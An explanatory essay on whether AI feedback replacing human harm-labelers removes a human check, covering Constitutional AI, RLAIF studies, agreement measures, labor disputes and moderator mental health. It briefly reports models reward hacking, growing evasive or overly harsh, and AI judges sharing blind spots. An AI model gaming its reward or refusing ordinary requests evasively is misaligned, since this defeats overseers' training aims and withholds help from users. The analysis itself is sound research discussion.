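# Does replacing human harm-labelers with AI feedback remove a meaningful human check?

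## How harm labels are made and what AI feedback replaces

A harm label is a recorded judgment that a piece of content is harmful, or that one of two answers from an AI model is less harmful than the other. Chatbot companies use these labels to train their models to avoid dangerous or abusive answers, and to test whether the training worked. At first the companies paid people, called harm-labelers and often hired through contractors, to read harmful requests and the model's answers and label them. Since late 2022, AI models have taken over part of this work. They apply written rules and cost far less than people, and nobody has to read something awful for each label. But no person looks at the labels a model makes, so the change may have removed a human check on AI systems.

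Whether replacing human labelers with AI feedback removes a meaningful human check depends partly on what the labelers did. Each labeler's judgments went into a dataset with tens of thousands of others, which was used to train a model. Labelers did not approve the model's answers before users saw them.

### From one comparison to a reward

Suppose someone asks a model for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Answer B recommends an app for the job. A harm-labeler reads both and marks A as less harmful. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, collected its early labels in roughly this way, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers saw a prompt with two answers from the model and picked one. For the harmlessness data, they also had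 to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to provoke a harmful answer.

The pick then helps to train a preference model. This is a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the answer's score. A common way to connect scores to picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Google used it for *Gemma* (2024), a family of open models, on pairs that human raters had compared. If rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, then

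P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap the predicted probability is 50%, and it climbs toward 100% as A pulls ahead.

Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the labels, and the usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. Write p for the predicted probability that A wins and q for the label. Then

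loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)].

One person's choice between answers A and B gives a hard label, where q is 1 for A and 0 for B. An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to decide whether content is harmful, or which answer is less harmful. It can give a soft label, such as q = 0.8, which means that it puts 80% of its probability on A.

With that label of 0.8 and equal scores, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training widens the gap between the scores to 1.386, p reaches 0.8 and the loss falls to its minimum of 0.500. Widening the gap to 3 would raise p to 0.95 and the loss to 0.649. The loss for a soft label is therefore lowest at a finite gap, here ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, whereas the loss for a hard label keeps shrinking as the gap widens. In practice, one network has to fit all the labels at once, so few pairs end up with exactly the gap that minimizes their own loss.

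In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers new prompts and the preference model scores each answer. The score serves as the reward, so training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone may learn to write strange text that happens to score well, which is usually called reward hacking. No labeler has to read any of these new answers. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward at this stage already comes from an AI model, even when humans supplied all the labels used to train that model.

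AI feedback means labels or preferences that an AI model produces and a developer uses for training. Training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change as a single substitution, in which RLAIF replaces the probability that a human prefers A to B with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The two remaining concerns are how closely the AI's preferences match people's and how training affects the mismatch.

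### Constitutional AI, step by step

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model criticizes or compares answers using a set of written principles called the constitution. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each stage of training and said they chose them in an ad hoc way for research. They hoped to need fewer human labels and get fewer evasive answers, but warned that automating decisions could obscure those decisions.

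1. **Critique.** The researchers start from a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, and which will therefore go along with many harmful requests. They give it a red-team prompt, such as the one about the neighbor's wifi, and it names an app. An instruction then tells the model to identify what was harmful in its own answer. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
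2. **Revision.** Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. Critique and revision repeat four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random. A pretrained model, one that has so far only learned to predict text, then trains on the revised answers together with ordinary helpful ones.
3. **AI comparison.** The model from step 2 writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the soft label.
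4. **Preference model.** The AI's comparisons for harmlessness go into one dataset with human comparisons for helpfulness, and a single preference model trains on the mixture.
5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 2 trains further, with the preference model's score as its reward.

When the researchers read samples from their largest model, they found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Most of this improvement came from the first revision.

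Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones in the basic version. In another version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped the labels between 0.4 and 0.6. In the formula above, a label of 0.6 stops widening the gap once it reaches only 0.405. Without the clamp, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

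The table shows who supplied what.

| Ingredient | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for harmlessness | AI feedback model | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | People | 135,296 |
| Red-team prompts written by hand | People | 42,496 |
| Further red-team prompts for steps 1 to 4 | AI model | 140,335 |
| Principles | Anthropic's researchers | 16 per stage |

AI feedback replaced a fairly narrow human task, which was comparing two answers to a harmful request and saying which was less harmful. The training data for the new models contained no human labels of that kind. Humans still supplied the helpfulness labels and 42,496 of the red-team prompts, which crowdworkers had obtained by talking to a model and baiting it into saying harmful things. That work also exposes people to harmful text, but a developer can reuse a prompt with later models, whereas a comparison applies only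 to two particular answers.

Crowdworkers also judged the trained models, making more than 18,000 comparisons between 24 snapshots. They rated the models trained on AI feedback as significantly more harmless than those trained on human harm labels. The researchers also found that models trained for too long became overly harsh or attached stock reassurance to most of their answers to red-team prompts, telling users they were valued and cared for. The training score had not discouraged this habit, and the researchers identified it as a fault by reading the answers themselves.

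### A direct comparison from 2023

The models in that comparison differed in more than their labels, since the Constitutional AI models had also gone through critique and revision. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner test at Google. They used a public Anthropic dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of answers in which crowdworkers had marked the safer one. They trained one preference model on those human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model of the time, produced for the same task. Each preference model then supplied the reward for training one of two otherwise similar chatbots, both built on the smallest PaLM 2.

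Human evaluators judged 88% of the chatbot's answers harmless when it was trained with AI feedback, 76% when it was trained with human feedback, and 64% with supervised training alone (before any reinforcement learning). Three raters assessed each item, marking each answer as harmless or harmful on its own instead of choosing between answers. The result would be much weaker evidence if an AI had judged the model trained with AI feedback. The gap between AI and human feedback was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for answer length (91%, 78% and 64%).

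Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two candidates in a summarization task, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%. They therefore collected each AI label twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities.

The AI labels matched the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels only 69% to 72% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. The preference model trained on human labels was slightly better than the one trained on AI labels at predicting which answer people would prefer (72.1% against 69.7%), but it produced the more harmful chatbot. Matching individual human labels more closely does not seem to guarantee a safer model, and some of the disagreement may well have been human error.

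There are good reasons for caution about the 88% harmless rate. The models are several generations old, and the rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot could raise it by dodging questions. Lee and colleagues themselves said that trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preferences in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

The same paper tested a shortcut that removes the preference model. An off-the-shelf language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the rescaled rating is the reward. People preferred the shortcut's summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with a labeler of the same size in 60% of comparisons. The researchers did not test the shortcut on harmlessness. It has a drawback for human oversight because it leaves no fixed set of labels that people could sample and read before training begins.

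### What laboratories do now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless still rely mainly on human feedback. The report also covers research on AI tools that help people evaluate difficult answers, and adds that nobody outside the companies knows how far the most advanced models depend on such tools. The laboratories' own documents describe some of their practices, but cover harm labels unevenly.

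In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI had already given two reasons for moving routine safety labeling away from people: human feedback is inefficient for repetitive tasks, and a change in safety policy can make existing labels obsolete. Its account of GPT-5 goes further. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies two scores from models, each between 0 and 1, so no person compares pairs of answers at this stage. One score measures how well an answer complies with a written content policy, and the other measures how helpful it is. A very helpful answer (0.9) that seriously breaks the policy (0) gets nothing, an equally helpful but borderline one (0.9 × 0.5) gets 0.45, and a safe but partial answer (0.6 × 1) gets 0.6.

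People are involved before and after the AI labeling. OpenAI's staff write the policy, and for the evaluation the company recruited outside reviewers to look at answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. Without seeing the policy, these reviewers rated 90% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as safe, against 85% for the older o3, which agreed with the direction of the automatic grades. Withholding the policy was a good choice, because reviewers who judge by it can only catch answers that break it. Without it, they may also notice answers that the policy permits but most people would call dangerous. But the reviewers were testing finished models, so their disagreements were averaged into the results and did not change the labels used in training.

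Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "assurance" tests that staff outside the model development team run before a release, using prompts that the developers do not see. Expert teams set the child safety thresholds that a model must meet. The findings also go to an internal safety council as part of the release review.

Anthropic, where Constitutional AI began, still uses paid human workers. In its September 2026 system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It used the same words in July for Claude Opus 5. In its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes a similar statement from 2025, that the training data for Claude 4 included material from data-labeling services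 and paid contractors. In the passage on crowd workers, Anthropic does not say how much of the preference selection concerns harm and how much concerns helpfulness, though that would be the most useful number to have.

Testing at Anthropic also mixes people and models. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. In its election tests, an AI model follows instructions from the company's policy experts and plays a user who tries to wear Claude down over several messages. In tests for biological and chemical weapons, the amount of human work depends on which model is being tested. Panels of experts and non-experts probed Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic used only automated methods to test Opus 5 because it judged that model no more capable than one already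 assessed.

Cost explains some of this. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey above, estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least about $183,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. A big laboratory can easily afford the larger sum, so the speed of relabeling after a policy change is probably the stronger attraction. But Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

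His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The difference matters because training with this loss function averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose A is better than B, and people pick B 20% of the time at random. Over many similar pairs, the average label is 0.8, and the preference model still learns to rank A higher. Now suppose an AI judge is almost always right but consistently picks the worse answer for one unusual type of request. Its overall error rate could be far below 20%, but the preference model would still learn the wrong preference for those requests.

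### Harm-labelers and content moderators

Public discussion often confuses harm-labelers with content moderators, who decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. Both are paid to read disturbing material, and AI models now do parts of both jobs. But a moderator who removes a video directly affects a particular user, who may appeal. A harm-labeler's choice of the less harmful of two answers has no immediate effect on anyone. It very slightly changes the scores of a preference model, which in turn influence the answers a chatbot gives to people the labeler will never hear about.

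A miss, which is a harmful item that a judge labels safe, therefore has different effects in moderation and in training. On a platform, a miss leaves a harmful post up where people can see it and report it. In training, one miss among 100,000 labels will hardly matter, but repeated misses of the same kind can teach a model that a whole class of harmful answers is acceptable. The labelers in the studies above read text, much of it written by models, while moderators also deal with photographs and video of real events.

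Most research on reviewers' health concerns platform moderators, and most research on AI judges comes from model evaluation. A finding from one setting may hold in the other, but that requires an argument.

### Measuring agreement between two judges

Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person is usually a question about agreement, and the obvious measure can mislead. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. When nearly everything is safe, two judges will agree most of the time even if neither has any idea what harm looks like. Kappa corrects for this:

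kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give.

Say a person and an AI judge each label 100 items. Both call 92 items safe and 2 harmful. They split on the other 6, with the person alone calling 3 of them harmful and the AI alone calling the other 3 harmful. Raw agreement is 94%. Each judge has called 95 items safe and 5 harmful, so if they had handed out those labels at random they would have agreed on "safe" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and on "harmful" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

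kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37.

If the person is right about all 100 items, the AI judge missed 3 of the 5 harmful ones. An AI judge that called everything safe would have higher raw agreement, at 95%, but a kappa of 0.

Chance agreement is lower, about 50%, when labelers compare two answers, because each answer has roughly an even chance of being preferred. The best match Lee and colleagues found between AI and human labels on harmlessness was 72%, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. That is slightly higher than the kappa for the two judges who agreed on 94 items out of 100.

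## The three main views and what counts as a meaningful check

Agreement scores measure how closely an AI judge's decisions match those of the people it replaces, but not whether those people's work was worth keeping. Some AI developers and platforms argue that replacing human reviewers is a gain, while moderators' unions and some industry insiders argue that it removes a check. Many of the same unions, along with digital rights groups, would keep people but change their working conditions and how much harmful material they see. Most of these arguments are about content moderators, but they largely apply to harm-labelers too.

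### The case for replacement

1. Reading harmful material for a living injures some of the people who do it.
2. The labels they produced were inconsistent, and nobody could say what tens of thousands of them added up to.
3. An AI judge can work from a short set of written principles, which anyone can read, criticize and edit.
4. So replacing harm-labelers spares people an injury and makes it easier to see what developers are training a model to do.

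The argument about inspection comes from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai and colleagues noted that human preference labels often remain private. They argued that publishing the labels would help little because nobody can "feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information".

In an earlier Anthropic project, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The crowdworkers were probably not to blame, because Anthropic had asked them which answer was more harmless, and "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as an answer can be. But the preference was buried in a large dataset that the company kept using. By contrast, when models trained on AI feedback became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers.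 The behavior seemed to improve, though they judged this by eye. Editing a sentence is easier than collecting new labels.

The same episode weakens one of the paper's main results. For the final comparison between models, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The people whose harm labels trained the earlier model had no such instruction, so the crowdworkers judged that model by a standard its training labels did not reflect. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this likely lowered its harmlessness scores. Some of the apparent advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from better instructions, which human labelers could have followed too.

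Anthropic's 2023 policy summary of *Constitutional AI* lists as one of the method's advantages that crowdworkers don't have to see potentially offensive outputs. OpenAI argued in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) that a model would label platform content more consistently than human moderators, who interpret policies differently and take time to absorb changes. In OpenAI's procedure, policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set using only the written policy. The experts then study the disagreements, reword unclear parts of the policy, and repeat the process. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours and would relieve moderators' "mental burden", but it still wanted people to handle complex edge cases.

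Meta took a similar position in March 2026. In a statement quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, the company said that people would still review content, while AI would take on work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content".

The weakest step is assuming that people who can read the principles can also understand the decisions. One principle from the 2022 research was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anyone can read that, but few people could predict from it which of two answers about safer drug use the AI judge would choose, because the label depends on how the model interprets the principle. Bai and colleagues hoped that having the model write out its reasoning would make its choices easier to follow.

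Anthropic has since moved away from one-line principles. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, explains at length the values and behavior the company wants from its model. Anthropic says the text directly shapes Claude's behavior, although the model may not always live up to it. A long explanation probably tells readers more about the company's aims, but it makes it harder to trace any single label to a particular sentence.

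### The case for keeping people

1. Written rules cover the harms that their authors thought of.
2. People who read a model's answers know things from outside the system, so they sometimes notice a harm that no rule mentions.
3. People can also refuse a task, complain to a union, talk to a reporter or testify to a parliament.
4. An AI judge that only applies the rules does none of this, so replacing people with one removes a source of warnings.

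Some of the best support for the view that AI feedback removes a meaningful check comes from the method's inventors. In the broader-impacts passage of *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not "thoroughly tested and *observed*" (italics in original), which could lead to "unforeseen failure modes". In the next sentence, they welcomed no longer needing "an army of human red teamers" for "rather unsavory work".

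The unsavory work in the passage is red teaming, so the promised relief does not directly apply to people who compare answers. The warning is about losing human observation, so it would hold even if an AI judge labeled every item correctly, because nobody would be reading when the model began to do something new.

Moderators' unions make a stronger claim. *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, concludes that AI "cannot replace human judgement" because models struggle with context, sarcasm, cultural nuance and new kinds of harmful content. The report draws on a survey of 206 moderators and more than forty interviews. Some people who have worked for Meta agree. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), a former trainer calls human reviewers essential. In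 *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an employee calls them "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions, though Meta replies that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people.

Both sides have something to gain, since unions represent people whose jobs are at risk and Meta wants to rely less on outside contractors. The union's claims about what AI can't do date from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The two sides also disagree about whether people or AI cope better with new harms. Meta's statement lists areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics" among the work better suited to AI, while UNI Global Union sees emerging harms as a reason to keep people.

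The argument from outside judgment also depends on labelers having room to use their judgment. For *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. "You have to just work like a computer," a TikTok moderator in Colombia said. "You pick the policies, no more." A person who is only allowed to match posts to policies does much the same task as an AI judge and has little chance to act on anything the policies leave out.

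People do sometimes speak out, and some have been suspended or fired after doing so. UNI Global Union describes a moderator in Germany who spoke to the country's parliament, the Bundestag, about working conditions. The contractor, Telus Digital, suspended the moderator and lifted the suspension only after the union took legal action. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 of a similar case in AI training, in which the contractor GlobalLogic fired workers who were improving Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.

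These cases show that reviewers can tell outsiders how they were treated. Neither case involved a labeler who spotted a dangerous pattern in a model and got it fixed, which is the evidence the argument most needs.

Labelers often know too little to raise that kind of alarm. Moderators interviewed by UNI Global Union believed that their labels trained AI systems, but no employer had told them what the labels were for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. One worker had labeled satellite images and wondered what they were used for.

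### The case for changing the work

The writer Charles Arthur, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), points out that we disapprove of having people moderate the worst content because it traumatizes them, but we also complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it.

Reformers argue that much of the injury comes from how companies organize the work, and that AI can handle most routine items but some still need a person. So they want companies to keep people for those items and treat them better. In *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, accepts that distressing content may come with the job but adds that "trauma does not have to".

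UNI Global Union proposes that nobody review the most disturbing material for more than one hour a day or five hours a week. It says companies should blur this material, show it in grayscale or cut it into excerpts, and should set no quotas for it. Moderators should be able to leave a distressing queue without a penalty, and get support for at least two years after their contracts end. The union points out that emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany face no productivity targets when they return to work after a critical incident.

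Groups that represent labelers ask for similar things. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the 800-member Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP (2025) that labelers must zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them for an AI system. The association was preparing a code of conduct for labeling platforms, which would improve the work rather than abolish it. In *How AI is already reshaping working conditions* (Kleshcheva, 2026), Ben Richards of UNI Global Union says he wants AI to "augment human capacities".

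The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a similar position out of concern for free expression. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, say the main benefit of automation is relief for moderators, but note that the people hired to train the models face similar conditions. In the second part of the series, EFF recommends that automated tools "help, not replace, human moderators". Software would flag and rank posts, and people would interpret context and decide sensitive cases.

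This position sounds like common sense, and I suspect most readers will lean toward it.

It is hard to carry out, partly because protections clash with performance targets. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to turn off blurring to label images precisely enough, and that using it hurt their performance scores. Two other moderators could switch off the worst content, but then received few or no tasks and no pay for that time. The exposure limit would also be expensive, because a company would need four people working five hours a week on such material to match one person who now spends 20.

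The other difficulty is deciding which answers people should review, since an AI judge usually does the sorting. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful. The AI judge confidently catches 70, is unsure about 20, and confidently labels the other 10 safe. If people review only the unsure cases, they will never see those 10 misses, even if they are well rested and well paid. Sorting may also leave reviewers with a higher share of difficult material, and UNI Global Union complains that AI passes the more complex cases to people.

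### Four tests of a meaningful check

EU legislation already requires human involvement in some automated moderation, and Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, examines the human rights standards that bear on those requirements. But a person can be involved without checking anything. A reviewer provides a meaningful check on an AI system to the extent that four things are true:

1. The reviewer's errors are independent of the system's errors.
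2. The reviewer is competent to judge the item in question.
3. The reviewer's verdict can change the outcome.
4. Someone outside the company can see the result.

Independence means the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on items the system gets wrong than on other items. Suppose the system mislabels 5% of items and the reviewer mislabels 20%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of items. If the reviewer is instead wrong on 80% of the items the system gets wrong, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, four times as many. The reviewer's overall error rate could be 20% in either case, so measuring that rate alone would not reveal the problem. Errors that two judges tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone.

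Competence depends on the item as well as the reviewer. A fluent Swahili speaker with no scientific training may be very good at recognizing threats in Swahili but unable to judge instructions for making a nerve agent. Reviewers also need enough time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those workers said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 13% said they always had adequate training for the tasks they received. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

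Content moderators who can remove a post easily pass the test of changing an outcome. Harm-labelers pass it only collectively, and only on the question they are shown. A labeler who notices a danger unrelated to the choice between A and B needs another way to report it, and some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were frustrated at being unable to give nuanced feedback.

Visibility matters because without it, a company can ignore an inconvenient verdict and nobody will know. Kleshcheva reports that many data workers must sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from discussing their work even with their families. UNI Global Union accepts that such agreements may protect client content, but wants them to exclude health, safety and working conditions. Under that rule, a labeler who saw a model give dangerous answers might still have to keep quiet about them.

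None of the tests requires the reviewer to be human. An AI judge could pass all four if it made different mistakes from the model under review, it knew the subject, its verdicts affected training, and outsiders could examine those verdicts.

A person can also fail all four. Suppose a contractor pays a rater to check a chatbot's answer about combining two medicines, and the answer is dangerously wrong. The rater has five minutes, no medical training, and instructions to look up anything unfamiliar by asking the same chatbot. The chatbot repeats its mistake, so the rater marks the answer safe. An objection would have made no difference, because the contractor's software discards ratings that differ from the majority and the other raters followed the same instructions. A nondisclosure agreement keeps the rater from telling anyone, and the company can still truthfully say that a human reviewed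 the answer.

The software in this example is invented, but the rest resembles what workers describe in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI models for GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something had instructions to ask Gemini and "be done in five minutes". According to the report, Google used to encourage raters to skip material that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

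### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much distress is acceptable for the sake of an extra safeguard. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions.

- How harmful is the work, and is the material or the job to blame? If quotas and insecure contracts do most of the damage, better conditions could prevent much of it. If the material does, people need to see less of it.
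- How good were the human labels? Exhausted or numb reviewers may have caught far less than the case for keeping people assumes.
- How closely do AI judges match people, especially on harmful items? A close match is reassuring only if the human labels were good.
- Do AI judges share the blind spots of the models they train? If they do, they could agree with people on nearly every ordinary item and still miss the failures that matter most.
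- What human control remains? Losing the labelers matters much less if people still write the rules, read a random sample of the AI's labels and can stop a release.

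## What reviewing harmful content does to the people who do it

Many content moderators are in poor psychological health. In four surveys published between 2024 and 2026, between a third and just over half of the moderators surveyed reported moderate to severe distress or enough symptoms to suggest depression. It is much less clear how much of this comes from the material and how much from quotas, low pay and insecure contracts. AI feedback takes away both the material and the job, so whether workers benefit depends partly on which was hurting them.

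Spence and Bifulco (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, describe interviews with 11 moderators who reviewed child sexual abuse material. The moderators had unwanted thoughts about the material, and these thoughts came back in situations that resembled it. They also described avoiding children and becoming cynical, anxious or detached.

These are similar to the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has allowed a diagnosis of PTSD from material seen on a screen, but only if the person viewed it as part of their job.

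### Moderators in five countries

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied two groups of moderators in *I've Seen Enough*. The first was 166 people who answered an online survey aimed at contractors' staff in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They were 28 on average and spent about three hours a day on distressing material. Two-thirds had reviewed child abuse material.

The second group was 19 moderators in the Seattle area. The researchers compared them with 26 data labelers and technology support workers who did not expect to see anything distressing in their jobs. The two Seattle groups were similar in age, education, pay and working hours. Everyone in Seattle filled in questionnaires and talked to a trained clinical interviewer, then did both again three months later. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no part in the design or analysis.

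| Share of each group | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labelers and support workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed questionnaire cutoff for PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Had current PTSD according to interviewer | no interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Passed questionnaire cutoff for depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Had a current mood disorder according to interviewer | no interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
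| Passed cutoff for physical symptoms such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Passed cutoff for hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8% for the international moderators. This is the same 43 people as in the 25.9% figure, but as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

In Seattle, interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison workers'. The difference was 1.50 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology study. But the moderators averaged 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80, and only one of the 19 met the criteria for a current diagnosis.

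The comparison is also weaker than it looks. Interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had seen material at work that could qualify, but only one comparison worker had. The comparison group's average of 0.04 is what 26 people would average if one scored 1 and the rest 0. So the difference seems to reflect mainly that moderators see traumatic material at work and the other workers don't, which is how the researchers chose the groups. On the questionnaire, which covered traumas from any part of a person's life, the two groups did not differ significantly.

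The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three moderators and none of the comparison workers, and 11 of the 19 moderators had ever had major depression, compared with 7 of the 26 other workers. But the paper's headline figure, an eightfold risk of mood disorder, is based on those three people, and the difference was no longer significant three months later. The researchers had no data from before anyone started the job, so some of the moderators may already have been depressed.

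### Why questionnaires and interviews disagree

Five of the Seattle moderators reached the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but an interviewer diagnosed only one with the disorder. The questionnaire adds up ratings of symptoms over the past two weeks, and a total of 27.5 or more counts as probable PTSD. Bad sleep, poor concentration and irritability, which have many causes, could account for much of that total. A diagnosis requires several kinds of symptom, all connected to a qualifying event, and an interviewer can check that connection by asking, for example, whether nightmares are about work or about a divorce.

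Suppose 10 of 100 moderators have PTSD. A questionnaire correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. Then 26 people pass the cutoff, about the same share as in the international survey, but only 8 of them have PTSD.

Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, warn that a screening score cannot prove a diagnosis. They add that someone with a low score may still need help, and that people may avoid a diagnosis for fear of stigma or trouble at work. The 25.9% is therefore best read as the share of moderators who ought to see a clinician, which is still a lot of people.

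Gauthier and colleagues compare their depression figures with worldwide estimates that between 2% and 10% of people have major depression in a given year. This exaggerates the difference, because their figures are based on a questionnaire cutoff, while the worldwide estimates are of the disorder itself. The Seattle comparison workers are a fairer baseline, and 31% of them met the same cutoff even though they didn't have to look at gruesome material.

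### Is it the material or the job?

If the material causes the harm, people who see more of it should be worse off. Researchers call this a dose effect, and they disagree about whether moderators show one.

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed 167 moderators, mostly women and mostly in Europe. They asked how often each person saw distressing material at work. Moderators who saw it every day reported more psychological distress, and more symptoms of secondary trauma (which comes from exposure to other people's suffering), than those who saw it less than once a month. The team recruited through social media, professional contacts and word of mouth, so moderators hurt by the job may have been more eager to respond.

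Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey inside a single company, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part, so self-selection is much less of a concern. In this survey, 34% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in the first, and daily exposure was again associated with more distress and more secondary trauma.

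Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between symptoms and how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material. Distress over unwanted memories of work predicted PTSD symptoms much better, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression.

The findings are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the surveys measured exposure differently. The two earlier ones compared people who saw distressing material daily with people who rarely saw it. Most of the moderators in the later study saw it for up to four hours a day, perhaps because their employers capped the hours. Comparing people with such similar exposure would not reveal much about whether the exposure is harmful.

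The estimate for hours was also imprecise. Among international moderators with a qualifying trauma, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.91. If the true figure were 1.91 and the relationship held at longer hours, going from two hours a day to eight would add about 11 points, a large step toward the cutoff of 27.5. The data are consistent with that increase, but also with none. Gauthier and colleagues say that a stronger link could emerge at longer hours.

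In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators talked to coworkers about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The survey's result is therefore closer to the Seattle team's than a quick summary suggests. Spence and DeMarco adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the role, but not for support at work, so their replication doesn't show whether the link holds once support is accounted for.

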